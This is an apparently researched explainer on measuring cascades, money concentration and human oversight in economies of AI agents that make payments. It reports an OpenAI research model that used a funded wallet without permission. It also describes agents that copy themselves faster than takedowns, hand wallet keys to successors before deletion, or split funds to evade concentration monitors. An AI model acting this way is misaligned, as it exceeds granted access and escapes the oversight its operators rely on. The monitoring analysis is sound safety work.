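In this market, a round trip from buyers to sellers and back multiplies the number of events by 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9. A round trip takes two generations, so the eigenvalue is the square root of 0.9, or about 0.95. Because this is below 1, cascades die out, even though each seller event triggers more than one buyer event. On average, one outside buyer event leads to 10 buyer events, including itself, and 6 seller events. If sellers' agents became slightly more responsive, raising 0.6 to 0.7, the round-trip factor would be 1.05 and the eigenvalue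 about 1.02, which would make the market unstable.

A few buyers' agents copying each other could have a similar effect. If the sellers stayed at 0.6 but each buyer event also triggered 0.1 further buyer events, the eigenvalue would be exactly 1. No firm could discover this by testing its own agents, because the instability depends on all the links together.

Versions of the model can also give events different weights, so that a large trade triggers more events than a small one. Bacry and colleagues note that these versions typically draw each event's weight independently of the others. That assumption would not fit the book loop, where each price depended directly on the one before. For prices or amounts, a monitor could use a simpler measure, the factor by which they change each round, which was 1.268 for the book's price.

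### Counting what each payment triggers

If payments carried job reference numbers, an analyst could estimate the branching ratio, n, by counting. But the triggered share of a day's payments can never reach 1, because each triggered payment has only one parent and at least one payment must have come from outside. In Sornette's simulations of markets that went through an episode with n = 1.35, a median of 92 percent of events were triggered. Someone who read this share as the branching ratio would wrongly conclude that the market had stayed stable.

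The analyst should instead follow the payments made in a short period and count the payments they trigger, including those made after the period ends. If 200 payments made between 12:00 and 12:01 trigger 270 more, n was 1.35 in that minute, regardless of the day's average. The count for very recent payments needs a correction because some of their effects have not happened yet. If influence fades as in the formula above, a payment has had, on average, 63 percent of its direct effects after one memory time.

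Reference numbers would not reveal feedback that runs through prices. If one agent's large order raises the price of computing power and fifty unrelated agents rush to buy before it rises further, no job connects their orders to the first one. Analysts could detect this feedback only from the timing of the orders, so they would need statistical methods like those used in finance.

### Feedback in a futures market, 1998–2010

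*Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets* (Filimonov and Sornette, 2012) estimated n for the E-mini, the futures contract at the centre of the flash crash. The events were 24.3 million changes in the mid-price, the average of the best buying and selling prices on offer, during regular trading hours from January 1998 to August 2010. Because the data gave times only to the nearest second, Filimonov and Sornette spread the events within each second at random. They divided the record into overlapping windows of 10, 20 or 30 minutes, assumed that μ, n and β were constant within each window, and found the values that made the observed timing most likely.

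| Period | Estimated n |
|---|---|
| 1998 to mid-2000 | About 0.3 |
| Mid-2000 to late 2002 | Rising from 0.3 to 0.6 |
| Late 2002 to 2006 | Rising from 0.6 to 0.7 |
| 2007 to August 2010 | Mostly 0.7 to 0.8 |

When the background is constant and n is below 1, n also equals the share of events that earlier events triggered. Filimonov and Sornette therefore concluded that since 2007 more than 70 percent of price changes had been reactions to earlier price changes rather than to news. They linked the rise to the growth of algorithmic trading.

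They also tested whether n was just another measure of activity. They kept each day's number of price changes but scattered the changes at random over the day, which destroyed any feedback. The real data gave clearly higher values of n than the scattered data.

On 27 April 2010, prices fell after Standard & Poor's cut Greece's credit rating. The fall and the surge in volume were similar to those in the flash crash on 6 May, but n stayed within its normal range. On 6 May, n rose from an average of 0.72 to 0.95 at the worst moment. About 15 minutes earlier, at 2:30 p.m., n was already unusually high, although the rate of trading was still rising much as it had on 27 April. These are two selected days, so they can't show how often n rises without a crash.

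### The dispute over the estimates

Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, studied the same contract and found that n had been close to 1 throughout 1998–2011. They argued that 30-minute windows miss slow feedback. They fitted two months of data at a time and let the influence of an event fade much more slowly, so that it could last for days.

To test this explanation, they generated artificial data in which n was always exactly 1 but reactions became faster over the years. They then analysed it with Filimonov and Sornette's method. The estimates were below 1 and rose steadily, much like the published ones. If Hardiman and colleagues were right, algorithmic trading had made the feedback faster but no stronger.

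Filimonov and Sornette (2013) replied in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* that long windows cause a larger error in the other direction. The number of price changes a day could vary by a factor of two to five within two months. If the model has no other way to account for this variation, the fit attributes it to feedback. Hardiman and colleagues had corrected for the usual pattern of trading within a day, but many days departed from it. On 18 September 2007, for example, trading jumped after an unexpectedly large cut in US interest rates.

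Filimonov and Sornette demonstrated the error with artificial data that contained no feedback. They matched the number of events on each day to the real market and otherwise placed them at random. The true n was 0, but the fit gave values around 1 for almost the whole 14 years. In another test, they joined two series that both had a true n of 0.5. A 40 percent difference between the background rates raised the estimate to 0.9. The standard check of whether a model fits its data did not reveal the problem.

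Later studies let the background rate vary. *The endo–exo problem in high frequency financial price fluctuations and rejecting criticality* (Wheatley, Wehrli and Sornette, 2019) strongly rejected the hypothesis that n = 1 in the markets it examined. *Scale-, time- and asset-dependence of Hawkes process estimates* (Wehrli, Wheatley and Sornette, 2021) found that n was usually far from 1 in both the E-mini and the euro–dollar market, and depended little on the length of the window. Assuming a constant background rate raised the estimate of n only slightly for windows of up to two hours, but by as much as 0.3 for windows of several days.

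These results are evidence against the claim that markets are always at the edge of instability, though Sornette is an author of both studies. Lee (2026) writes in *Event definition and the branching ratio* that the right value is still debated, and shows that the estimate also depends on what counts as an event. US shares trade on more than a dozen exchanges, and the combined feed often records a single price move as two, less than a millisecond apart. In the eight stocks Lee examined, the raw data showed about three times as much triggering within one second as the cleaned data.

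Lee also found that the estimated total n changes with the flexibility of the background rate, and that two standard criteria disagree about how flexible it should be. Lee therefore recommends reporting only triggering within a fixed time, such as one or ten seconds. *Minimax and adaptive inference for branching ratios under long memory* (2026) shows mathematically that when influence fades very slowly, it is almost impossible to distinguish from a change in the background. An estimate of exactly 1 is especially suspect. According to *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026), a study of market data from the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, it points to a changing market, a badly chosen model or a numerical problem rather than a market that is really critical.

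### Finding a brief runaway

For an early warning, the average n matters less than whether n has recently risen above 1. Sornette's 2026 paper shows that a standard fit can be badly wrong about this. In its simulations, n was 0.65 except during one episode, eight memory times long, when it was 1.35. A fit that assumed a constant n gave a median estimate of 0.96. Anyone relying on that estimate would conclude that the market was always close to running away, when it was safely stable except during that one episode.

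Measuring the growth rate directly is not a reliable alternative. In one simulated episode with n = 1.10, Sornette estimated n from the growth in three short stretches and got 1.41, 1.21 and 1.32.

Sornette's method allows n to change during the record and finds the most likely start and end of an episode. It also estimates the probability that each event came from outside or from a particular earlier event. Its power to detect an episode depends on (n − 1)√N, where N is roughly the number of events in the episode whose effects are already visible. Halving n − 1 therefore quadruples the number of events needed, and an episode with n = 1.02 would need about 300 times as many as one with n = 1.35. Agent markets could supply a very large number of events, but an analyst would have to collect them before the damage was done.

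The method also tests whether a burst of feedback or a burst of outside activity better explains the data. In simulations with only an outside surge, it falsely detected a burst of feedback less than 1 percent of the time. But if the analyst assumed the wrong memory time, an outside surge could look like a runaway.

Sornette tried the method on the 2015 outbreak of the respiratory disease MERS in South Korea, treating each person falling ill as an event. In hindsight, it showed that spread by the hospital cases had collapsed by 28 May, two weeks before a standard measure of transmission fell below 1. In real time, the gain would have been only a few days. Anyone monitoring agent payments should expect a similar gap between what they can reconstruct later and what they can know at the time.

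### The same traps in agent payments

Nearly all of these problems would affect estimates for x402. For example, if the three wallets that paid themselves in November 2025 ran on a timer, none of their payments triggered another. But if the model had a constant background rate for the whole month, its estimate of feedback would probably include much of the sudden rise in payments.

Timing is another difficulty because a blockchain records payments in blocks and gives every payment in a block the same time. In 2013 Filimonov and Sornette simulated purely random events, about seven a second, and grouped them into one-second bundles. When they spread each bundle over a single millisecond, as if the times had been accurate to the millisecond, the estimated n was 0.86, although the true value was 0. Batched settlement would add to this problem.

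A monitor's choice of events could also create apparent feedback, as the share-price feed does. If a monitor recorded both the signed payment and its settlement, every purchase would produce two closely linked events, and n would be about 0.5 even if no purchase led to another. Recording each purchase once, when the buyer's agent signs it, would be safer. Because the level of n depends so much on these choices, a change in n under a fixed method is probably better evidence than the level itself.

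### Fleets that share a model

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, apply these ideas to fleets of AI agents that run on the same foundation model, a general AI model on which companies build many different products. Both are at the US Federal Reserve but write in a personal capacity. One agent's failure can cause others to fail, and a spectral radius marks the point at which such cascades become critical, as it does for buyers and sellers. A fault in the shared model can also affect every agent at once, and a larger fleet does not reduce this risk.

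Payment records might not distinguish a cascade, in which agents trigger one another, from many agents reacting separately to the same event. If a thousand agents with the same model read the same news and sell within a second, none of them has triggered another, but the burst would look much like a cascade. The difference matters because cutting the links between agents can stop a cascade but doesn't fix a fault they all share. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring can't remove this shared risk.

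Feedback can also arise when agents defer to each other, as a simplified model shows. Suppose 2 percent of agents would sell on their own judgement, and deference adds d times the final share of agents selling, s. Then s = 0.02 + ds, so s = 0.02/(1 − d). At d = 0.5, 4 percent of the agents end up selling, and at d = 0.9, 20 percent do. The multiplier, 1/(1 − d), is the same as in the Hawkes process, with d in place of the branching ratio.

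Nagaraj and Lee call their numbers illustrative and say that calibrating them to real data is the main open problem. Their work is therefore a reason to estimate the triggering matrix for agent fleets, but it doesn't show how close any real fleet is to the threshold.

### Agents that keep switching providers

Feedback loops can also form among agents that are only trying to get a better deal. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, classifies systems by how much governance the agents share. In the most open kind, agents from many organisations interact on public infrastructure with no central authority. Failures there can arise from the population of agents as a whole, which no single organisation's controls cover.

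In a hypothetical market, a thousand buyer agents use two providers of computing power and compare their waiting times each minute. Provider A has 550 customers and B has 450. Moving 50 agents would even the load, but each agent decides without knowing what the others will do, and 110 move. Now A has 440 customers and B has 560, so B is slower. If the agents react just as strongly to the new imbalance, 132 move back to A, then 158 move to B. Each wave is 1.2 times the size of the last, until there are no more agents to move.

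The number of purchases would never change, so a monitor would have to count switches to detect the loop. If a random half of the agents waited a minute before reacting, only 55 would move in the first wave and the imbalance would nearly disappear. In an open market, though, no single operator could impose this delay on everyone else's agents.

### Measuring feedback in simulated markets

Simulated markets let researchers study feedback loops between agents without risking anyone's money. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) names two simulations, ASFM and TwinMarket, whose traders are built on language models. It places them in an older tradition of computer models in which different kinds of traders produce bubbles and crashes by interacting. It also lists When Agents Trade, which evaluates language-model traders on live share and cryptocurrency markets. A trader's results in such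 a test don't measure how strongly its trades cause other agents to trade.

Gong also proposes a model of how agents' design affects the market. It accounts for how much the agents differ from each other, how directly their decisions become trades, how concentrated their infrastructure is, and how much supervisors can see. All of these could plausibly affect the branching ratio or the ability to measure it. But Gong's empirical work, which is explicitly exploratory, covers only how share prices reacted to announcements about AI agents' capabilities and doesn't estimate feedback between agents.

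A simulation would allow a much more direct estimate of feedback than a real market does. Researchers could save the state of the market, run it forward twice, and add one extra order to the second run. If the extra order led to four more on average, the total effect would be five orders. That total equals 1/(1 − n), where n is the average number of orders each order directly triggers, so n would be 0.8. Language models' answers vary by chance, so this would take many pairs of runs. Researchers could then replace a mixture of models with copies of a single one and see whether n rose.

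The researchers could use the same runs to test the monitor by giving a Hawkes estimator only the order times, as a payment network might record them, and comparing its estimate of n with the value they had measured by adding orders. They could repeat the test with a sudden rush of new customers, a fault in a shared model, and times rounded to the nearest block, to find out which of these falsely raise its estimate of feedback.

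## Measuring who controls agents' money and whether it circulates among them

The branching ratio counts events regardless of their size, so it can't show whether money is piling up with a few agents or circulating among many. Either could make an agent economy harder to stop. A group of agents with large reserves could keep buying computing power after its customers had left, and agents that earn mostly from each other would lose little income if people spent less.

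### Money agents can spend, control or own

Most of the money that agents handle in 2026 belongs to someone else, who lets them spend it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of agents that trade, defines an agent's "digital wallet" as a blockchain wallet, an account that a company holds for the agent, or permission to charge somebody's card or bank account. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) describes ready-made tools, such as Coinbase's AgentKit, that let an agent manage a crypto wallet. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) argues that such wallets don't make agents autonomous, because whoever runs an agent's servers can still shut it down, even if the agent can pay without asking for approval.

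An agent can spend money that nobody gave it. On 26 June 2026, an internal OpenAI research model working on a crypto trading app needed tokens to pay the fees for a test. When it couldn't get free ones, it used a funded wallet without permission, according to *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026). The tokens came from a test network and had little real-world value, but a monitor that tracked only the agent's own budget would have missed the payment.

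Money that an agent controls and no person can recall is much rarer. In principle, the agent only needs a key that no person has a copy of. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Sovereign Agent* that nobody can disable a crypto wallet at the level of the blockchain protocol. The coins in it may be less secure, since Circle can block an address from moving USDC. The operator could also switch off the agent, but that would leave the money in the wallet, where nobody could recover it.

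Qu and colleagues describe four levels of independence for agents. At the first, a sponsor pays the agent's bills. At the second, the agent earns at least as much as it costs to run, but the company that hosts it can still stop it. At the third, the agent copies itself onto new servers faster than people can take the copies down. At the fourth, it also rewrites its own strategies and code.

The researchers found no agent at the fourth level as of April 2026, but they list partial cases. Truth Terminal is a chatbot that manages a social-media account and a crypto wallet, and Spore.fun is an environment in which agents reproduce and compete. Most such projects had a single source of income, typically issuing joke cryptocurrencies. Agents earned little from ordinary work. One agent published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, and in a test on freelance jobs, even leading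 agents completed only about 2.5 percent of them. Those results predate today's models, so they are weak evidence about what an agent could earn now.

No agent legally owns money, because no legal system has yet made an AI system a legal person, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes. In *The Agent Economy*, Xu (2026) proposes that agents become owners, earning cryptocurrency and using it to pay for their own computing power and electricity. Xu correctly writes that a person always holds the legal identity and bank account behind today's agents, but says the same of keys, which software can hold.

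An agent that runs a company would come closer to ownership. John Nay, the founder and chief executive of Norm Ai, argued in 2023 that the law in several US states doesn't clearly prevent this. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026), Nay and Delaware's Secretary of State, Patibanda-Sanchez, propose an "artificial intelligence company" that an AI agent would manage day to day. The company could hold property and be a party to lawsuits. Its single member would be responsible for keeping it adequately funded, and the company would have to keep an activity log. Officials could suspend it or ask a court to dissolve it.

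A draft of the bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026), would also require that the member be able to terminate the agent. The news site Spotlight Delaware expected the bill to reach lawmakers in 2027. Even if it passes, the company would own the money and the agent would only manage it.

A payment ledger doesn't distinguish these cases, so a monitor would need to know who can revoke the agent's access to each wallet and who legally owns the balance.

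### How concentrated the money is

Economists have several ways to measure how unevenly a market's money is distributed. Suppose there are n holders, and holder i has a share s_i of the total. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index adds up the squares of the percentage shares:

HHI = Σ (100·s_i)²

It is close to 0 when many small holders share the money and 10,000 when one holder has everything. The Gini coefficient compares every holder with every other:

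G = Σ_i Σ_j |s_i − s_j| / (2n)

A third measure is the smallest number of holders who together have over half. With shares ranked from largest to smallest, it is the smallest k for which

s_1 + s_2 + … + s_k > ½

Suppose 100 wallets each hold 1 percent of the money in a market, and an investigator finds that three operators control 40, 40 and 20 of them.

| | Counting wallets | Counting operators |
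|---|---|---|
| Herfindahl–Hirschman index | 100 | 3,600 |
| Gini coefficient | 0 | 0.13 |
| Fewest holders with over half | 51 | 2 |

In their 2023 merger guidelines, US competition authorities treated a market with an index above 1,800 as highly concentrated. By that standard, this market goes from very competitive to highly concentrated even though no money changes hands.

The Gini coefficient hardly changes because it measures inequality among holders, and three large holders can hold similar amounts. It also depends heavily on who counts as a holder. Adding 97 empty wallets to the three operators would raise it from 0.13 to 0.97, while the other two measures would stay the same. The Gini coefficient is therefore a poor choice for a market where wallets are almost free.

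x402 data show the same effect of grouping, with 112 payer wallets shrinking to three operators. The index is just as misleading for the accounts that facilitators use to submit payments. Ling and colleagues calculated an index of 292 across 129 of these accounts, which would normally indicate strong competition. But Coinbase alone handled 64 percent of settlements, which puts the index for facilitators above 4,000.

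*A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) records who owned the first 10,000 agents in the ERC-8004 registry. They belonged to 394 wallets, and ten wallets held 51.4 percent of the agents. The Gini coefficient was 0.863. But the largest wallet held only 7.79 percent, so the Herfindahl–Hirschman index can't have been above 779.

The true concentration would be higher if one operator owned several of the 394 wallets, and lower if some of the large wallets belonged to platforms. Xiong and colleagues found, for example, that the platform UniAgent held 1,243 identities in a shared contract.

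The number of agents someone owns is also a poor guide to how much money they control. An agent's registered owner and the wallet it pays from can differ, and agents can share a wallet. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) traced 746 registered identities to 605 wallets.

### How often the same dollar goes round

Concentration describes who has the money at a given moment, but not whether agents still depend on human customers for it. One possible measure of this dependence is the recirculation rate, c, which is the fraction of the money agents receive that they then pay to other agents. It is an illustrative measure, not an established statistic, but it uses the same arithmetic as the spending multiplier in economics.

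Suppose someone puts a dollar into an agent's wallet. Agents receive the whole dollar once, a fraction c of it a second time, c² a third time, and so on. On average, agents receive each dollar

1 + c + c² + … = 1/(1 − c)

times before it leaves. That is twice if c is 0.5 and ten times if c is 0.9. If people put in $1 million a month and c stays at 0.5, agents receive a total of $2 million a month. If c then rises to 0.9 and stays there, the total climbs to $10 million. Volume has grown fivefold with no more human money coming in.

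In the earlier example, suppose the furniture company gives its agent F-12 $40. F-12 pays it all to the analyst agent, C-7, which pays $6 to the data firm's agent. The three agents receive $40, $40 and $6, or $86 in total, and $46 of that came from other agents. So c is 46/86, or about 0.53, and agents received each original dollar 2.15 times on average.

The recirculation rate is based on dollar amounts, while the branching ratio is based on the number of payments. If a $40 order triggers three ten-cent purchases, those purchases add three to the count of triggered payments but only 30 cents to the recirculated money.

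With c below 1, an agent economy still needs money from outside. If people stopped paying in when c was 0.9, and agents had no savings to spend, payments between them would shrink by a tenth each round and fall below a tenth of their original level after 22 rounds. At 0.99, that would take 230 rounds. This is less than four hours if a round takes a minute, but if a round takes a week, agents could keep trading for more than four years after people stopped paying in.

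The rate c doesn't measure how much agents save. If agents pay half their income to each other, c is 0.5 whether they pay the other half to people or pay people a tenth of their income and keep the remaining 40%, even though their reserves grow quickly in the second case. A monitor should therefore report the fractions of income that agents pay to each other, pay to everyone else, and keep.

The monitor also has to recognise the agents. If the true c is 0.9 and money is spread evenly among agents, a monitor that recognises only a random 80 percent of them will measure 0.72. That would imply that agents receive each dollar about 3.6 times instead of ten.

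The nearest published measure is Ling and colleagues' "inflation factor" for groups of linked wallets on x402. They divide a group's total settlements by the number that went to someone outside it. This is 1/(1 − c), calculated from the number of payments instead of dollars and for one group instead of the whole market. The highest factor they found was 7,801. The 337 wallets that paid the lnpay hub had received $1,261,430 through x402, all but $314 of it from one another.

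### What a high rate can mean

A high recirculation rate has at least four possible explanations, some of them harmless.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| A long supply chain | Independent owners, a different product at each step, and a first order from a person or ordinary business |
| A firm's internal accounts | One legal owner on both sides, and outside customers in the firm's books |
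| Wash trading (fake trade with oneself) | Money that returns to whoever funded the buyers, and no sign of delivery |
| Production detached from human demand | Independent owners and real deliveries, but output that only other agents use |

Internal accounts and wash trading are easy to confuse, because wallet providers and wash traders can both fund thousands of buyers from one account. Ling and colleagues look at where the money goes after the seller is paid. A facilitator passes a payment to the seller and never returns it, so a seller that sends the money back to the account that funded the buyers has made a separate, deliberate transfer. Perfectly regular timing is weaker evidence of wash trading, since a real agent may also buy on a schedule. Proof that a server delivered something would be better evidence than either money flows or timing, but it has to come from outside the blockchain.

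Production detached from human demand is the hardest case to detect, because every sale may be genuine. In a small version of the Hollow Economy, agents might buy market reports in order to write market reports, which other agents buy for the same purpose. Someone would have to follow the products as well as the money to find out how much of the output reaches a person or an ordinary business. National statisticians do something similar when they calculate GDP, which leaves out the goods that firms use up in making other goods.

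Prices can also help explain a rise in c. If agents are specialising, as firms do in a long supply chain, people should get more or better output for the same money. Specialisation becomes a much less likely explanation if agents' receipts grow fivefold and their human customers get nothing extra.

### Finding groups in the graph

*Distributional AGI Safety*, by Tomašev and colleagues, proposes looking for groups of agents in the interaction graph, where points represent agents and lines represent dealings between them. They worry about an "intelligence core", a stable group of agents that exchange a great deal of information and can do together what none could do alone. The warning would be stronger if the group also gained resources and suddenly became better at solving problems. They also suggest detecting collusion by searching for circular payments among supposedly independent agents.

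The x402 study shows how much the result depends on the search method, although Ling and colleagues weren't looking for intelligence cores. They used label propagation, in which every wallet starts with its own label and repeatedly adopts the most common label among its trading partners, weighted by the number of payments. Wallets that end up with the same label form a group. The 20 largest groups accounted for 93 percent of settlements, and most consisted of a hub and the wallets that paid it. Repeated runs with different random starts produced nearly the same main groups.

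The researchers also searched for the densest part of the graph and found 94 wallets, each linked to at least 58 of the others. None of the high-volume operators was among them. Searching only for dense clusters would have missed the operators behind most of the payments.

Analysts also have to leave out the facilitators, which handle everyone's payments and would make unrelated groups look like one. Even a perfect payment graph would miss agents that cooperate without paying each other, for instance by exchanging free messages.

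### When agents copy, split or disappear

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that methods designed for human social networks would need extending, because agents can be copied, deleted and restarted, or can act through proxies. Splitting money among wallets is the simplest way to defeat a concentration measure. A group with 40 percent of a market's money adds 1,600 to the Herfindahl–Hirschman index if it uses one wallet, but only 4 if it spreads the money evenly over 400 wallets.

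How easily a monitor can detect copies of an agent depends on how the copies share money. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements. If all the copies use one wallet, they are easy to find and the developer can cut off their funds. If each copy has its own wallet but sends part of its surplus to one shared with the developer, the regular transfers form a star in the transaction graph. If each copy keeps everything it earns, the only visible link may be the payment that started it. They expect the first two arrangements to appear earlier because they make money for developers. Graph detection would therefore work best on the copies that developers have most reason to make, but it would work least well on copies that keep all their earnings, which are also the hardest to stop.

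An agent whose operator is about to delete it could give its wallet's key to a successor. Because this involves no payment, the ledger would not show that control of the wallet had changed.

Tomašev and colleagues would tie each agent, and any agents it helps create, to its owner's verified legal identity, so that its money would count towards the same owner's total however often it split. But this works only for agents whose owners have registered them, and companies might multiply too. Markovic (2026), in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, reports two researchers' warning that such companies could escape accountability by cloning themselves. Delaware's draft bill would make this harder, since each new test would need its own application and a committee's approval. But the applicant would have to be an organisation rather than an individual, so an investigator might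 have to trace several companies to find a person.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) suggests counting property holders. It proposes the "A-corp", a company run by AI systems and owned by identifiable people. An A-corp could act only with a secure digital certificate, so the agents in charge would have a strong reason to share control only with agents that had the same goals. A-corps whose agents chose badly would lose their money and computing power and go out of business. Over time, the paper argues, each surviving A-corp would behave like a single agent with stable goals, however many copies worked inside it. This prediction is theoretical, but the accounting idea is useful without it, because measuring concentration requires knowing who controls the money, not how many agents there are.

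### Limits on accumulation, and the people behind the agents

Tomašev and colleagues want to prevent any single agent, owner or group of agents from gaining outsized power and computing capacity. They suggest taxing excessive accumulation and inspecting those who appear to seek power. If one group began to monopolise resources, a circuit breaker could slow it down or limit what it uses.

Any fixed limit would give a group a reason to split up or stay just below it. The researchers suggest keeping the exact triggers secret, as financial auditors do, but this would make it harder for an honest company to know whether it was about to break the rules. Applying the limit to legal owners would remove the benefit of splitting wallets.

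One objection to focusing on groups of agents is that it misses the likelier danger of people using agents to concentrate wealth. The current evidence favours this view. People and companies legally own all the money that agents handle, and developers have good reason to choose arrangements that pay developers. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues cite early evidence that more capable AI assistants negotiate better deals for their users, so people who can afford the best agents may pull further ahead. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) warns that legal personhood for AI could let people who use agents to concentrate wealth hide behind "synthetic fronts".

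The same data could reveal both dangers if the monitor calculated concentration twice, once by group and once by owner. Suppose ten groups of agents each hold 10 percent of a market's money. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index by group is 1,000. If one investor owns six of the groups and the other four have separate owners, the index by owner is 4,000. The index could instead be low by owner and high by group if agents belonging to thousands of people acted together because they shared a model.

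Data on human owners would be less complete. Once an investor moves profits from an agent's wallet to a bank account or into shares, a monitor would need tax or company records to follow the money. The people with the most to hide might also influence the monitor. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful interests could capture the central bodies that oversee agent markets, then disable the safeguards or use them against others.

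## Measuring human oversight directly

Agent share, feedback and concentration describe what agents do, but not whether people still understand and control it. Two markets could have identical payment records, and therefore the same number of payments, branching ratio and distribution of money among operators. In one, people set every budget, check a sample of purchases each day and can name the owner of any agent. In the other, the staff who set up the agents have left and nobody reads the reports. A monitor can only tell the two markets apart by measuring what the people are doing.

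### Six candidate measures

The measures below are candidates, not established statistics. Each comes with a way to collect it and a way it can go wrong.

| Measure | How to collect it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction of transactions a person approved | Payment mandates that record whether a person was present, or approvals in the activity log | People may approve without reading |
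| Fraction reviewed afterwards | Reviewers' sign-offs, matched to payment records | A glance counts as a review |
| Override rate, or how often people reject, reverse or interrupt an agent's action | Rejections, refunds and interruptions in the log | It falls when agents improve and also when reviewers stop looking |
| Time from error to discovery | Incident records with both dates | Errors that nobody finds have no discovery date |
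| Time to stop an agent and its sub-agents | Unannounced drills | A drill may leave out sub-agents that other companies host |
| Fraction traceable to a responsible person | Random transactions, with an attempt to reach the person behind each | The named owner may not know the agent exists |

Apart from the mandates, little of this information appears in payment records. A supervisor would have to get it from firms, and a firm whose staff have stopped checking has little reason to admit it. Drills and random checks are harder to fake than totals that firms report themselves. To measure traceability, an auditor could pick 200 payments at random and give the firm one working day to find someone who can explain each one. If the firm does so for 150 of them, its traceability is 75 percent, give or take about 6 points.

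A stopping drill should measure the time until any sub-agent makes its final payment, counting the slowest one. If eleven sub-agents stop within five seconds but a twelfth, on another company's servers, keeps buying for 40 minutes, the stopping time is 40 minutes.

### What twenty reviewers can check

Suppose agents make 10,000 transactions an hour, and 20 reviewers each check 30 an hour. Together they check 600, or 6 percent. If volume doubles and the team stays the same size, they check only 3 percent, but a firm that reported only the number of reviews would still report 600 an hour.

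Whether 6 percent is enough depends on the error. If reviewers choose transactions at random, a one-off error has a 94 percent chance of escaping review. A faulty agent that repeats its error is easier to find. If p is the fraction reviewed, the chance that a reviewer sees at least one of k bad transactions is

1 − (1 − p)^k

This passes one half after 12 bad transactions if p is 6 percent, and after 23 if p is 3 percent.

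Reviewers could instead check the 600 largest payments. That might cover most of the money, but it would miss a loop of two-cent payments. A mixture, such as 400 large payments and 200 random ones, would give reviewers a chance of finding the loop. The random sample would also let the firm estimate the error rate across all its transactions.

Catalini and colleagues build a similar limit into their model of the Hollow Economy. In it, alignment, the match between what agents do and what people intend, needs more upkeep as agents outpace the people checking them. Any fixed amount of human oversight has an "alignment maintenance frontier", beyond which alignment decays unless institutions add capacity, for example with tools that make agents' behaviour easier to see.

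For example, suppose 12 faults a day appear in the agents' instructions and reviewers can find and fix 15, so no backlog builds up. If twice as many agents produce 24 faults a day, 9 go unfixed each day, and after 100 working days the backlog reaches 900, even though the reviewers are fixing more faults than before. The frontier is a line in a theoretical model and has not been measured for any real market. But a firm could track its backlog of known faults, and steady growth would suggest that it had crossed the line.

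### More agents that act

The kind of work that needs checking is also changing. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, examined 177,436 public agent tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Some tools only let an agent read data or reason about it, while "action" tools let it change something, such as a file or the balance of a crypto wallet. Action tools' share of downloads rose from 27 percent in November 2024 to 65 percent in February 2026. MCP servers are the programs that offer these tools. Stein counted 47 that could make payments in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026.

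Downloads are a rough proxy because they count installations, not use. Stein could match only a fifth of the servers to download data, and had to assume that each installation meant one use of every tool on the server. Much of the growth came from general-purpose tools that operate a browser or a computer, which makes it hard to know what the agents did with them. The 65 percent figure therefore doesn't measure the share of agents' actions that change something, or whether anyone approved them. It does suggest that oversight now matters more, because a mistake by an agent that can only read may mislead its user, but a mistaken cryptocurrency payment is hard to reverse.

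Some firms still supervise their agents closely. Stein cites a survey in which 68 percent of those deploying agents kept them on restrictive settings, typically allowing them at most ten steps before a person intervened.

### Approvals and interruptions

The most detailed data on how people supervise agents come from programmers who use Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which the company published in February 2026, found that new users let the agent run without approving individual actions in roughly 20 percent of sessions. This rose to over 40 percent by the time users had completed about 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) compared with 5 percent for new users, as Blockchain News reported.

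Experienced users approve fewer actions individually but interrupt more often, so the two measures taken separately lead to opposite conclusions about how much they supervise. Anthropic's explanation is that people stop checking each action in advance and step in when something needs their attention. That is plausible, but part of the pattern has a simpler explanation. A user who reviews each action in advance can stop a bad one by refusing it, while a user who has switched approvals off can only interrupt. Manual approval was also the default setting, according to the study (reprinted in The Greek Courier), so some of the shift may just be people adjusting the product to their taste.

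The agent also starts some of the checking itself. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. A monitor should count these pauses separately from human interruptions, since an agent won't ask if it doesn't realise it has misunderstood its task. In the longest sessions, the time Claude Code worked before stopping nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45.

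Programmers can test code and usually undo a change, so people who supervise payments may behave differently.

### Approval by habit

Users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). We can't tell from this figure whether users read the prompts. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent of commands, and someone who approves without reading would approve all of them. At 200 prompts a day, their records would be identical on about four days in five. The same users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude proposed, so they evidently read some of what it shows them.

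Planted errors can show whether people are reading requests or approving them out of habit. A research vendor ran a coding study for Anthropic with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers rejected the command in 143 sessions (13.6 percent). The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

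If the 20 reviewers in the earlier example were no more attentive than this, they would catch 0.8 percent of errors instead of 6 percent. A faulty agent could then make 84 bad transactions before the chance of catching it exceeded 50 percent.

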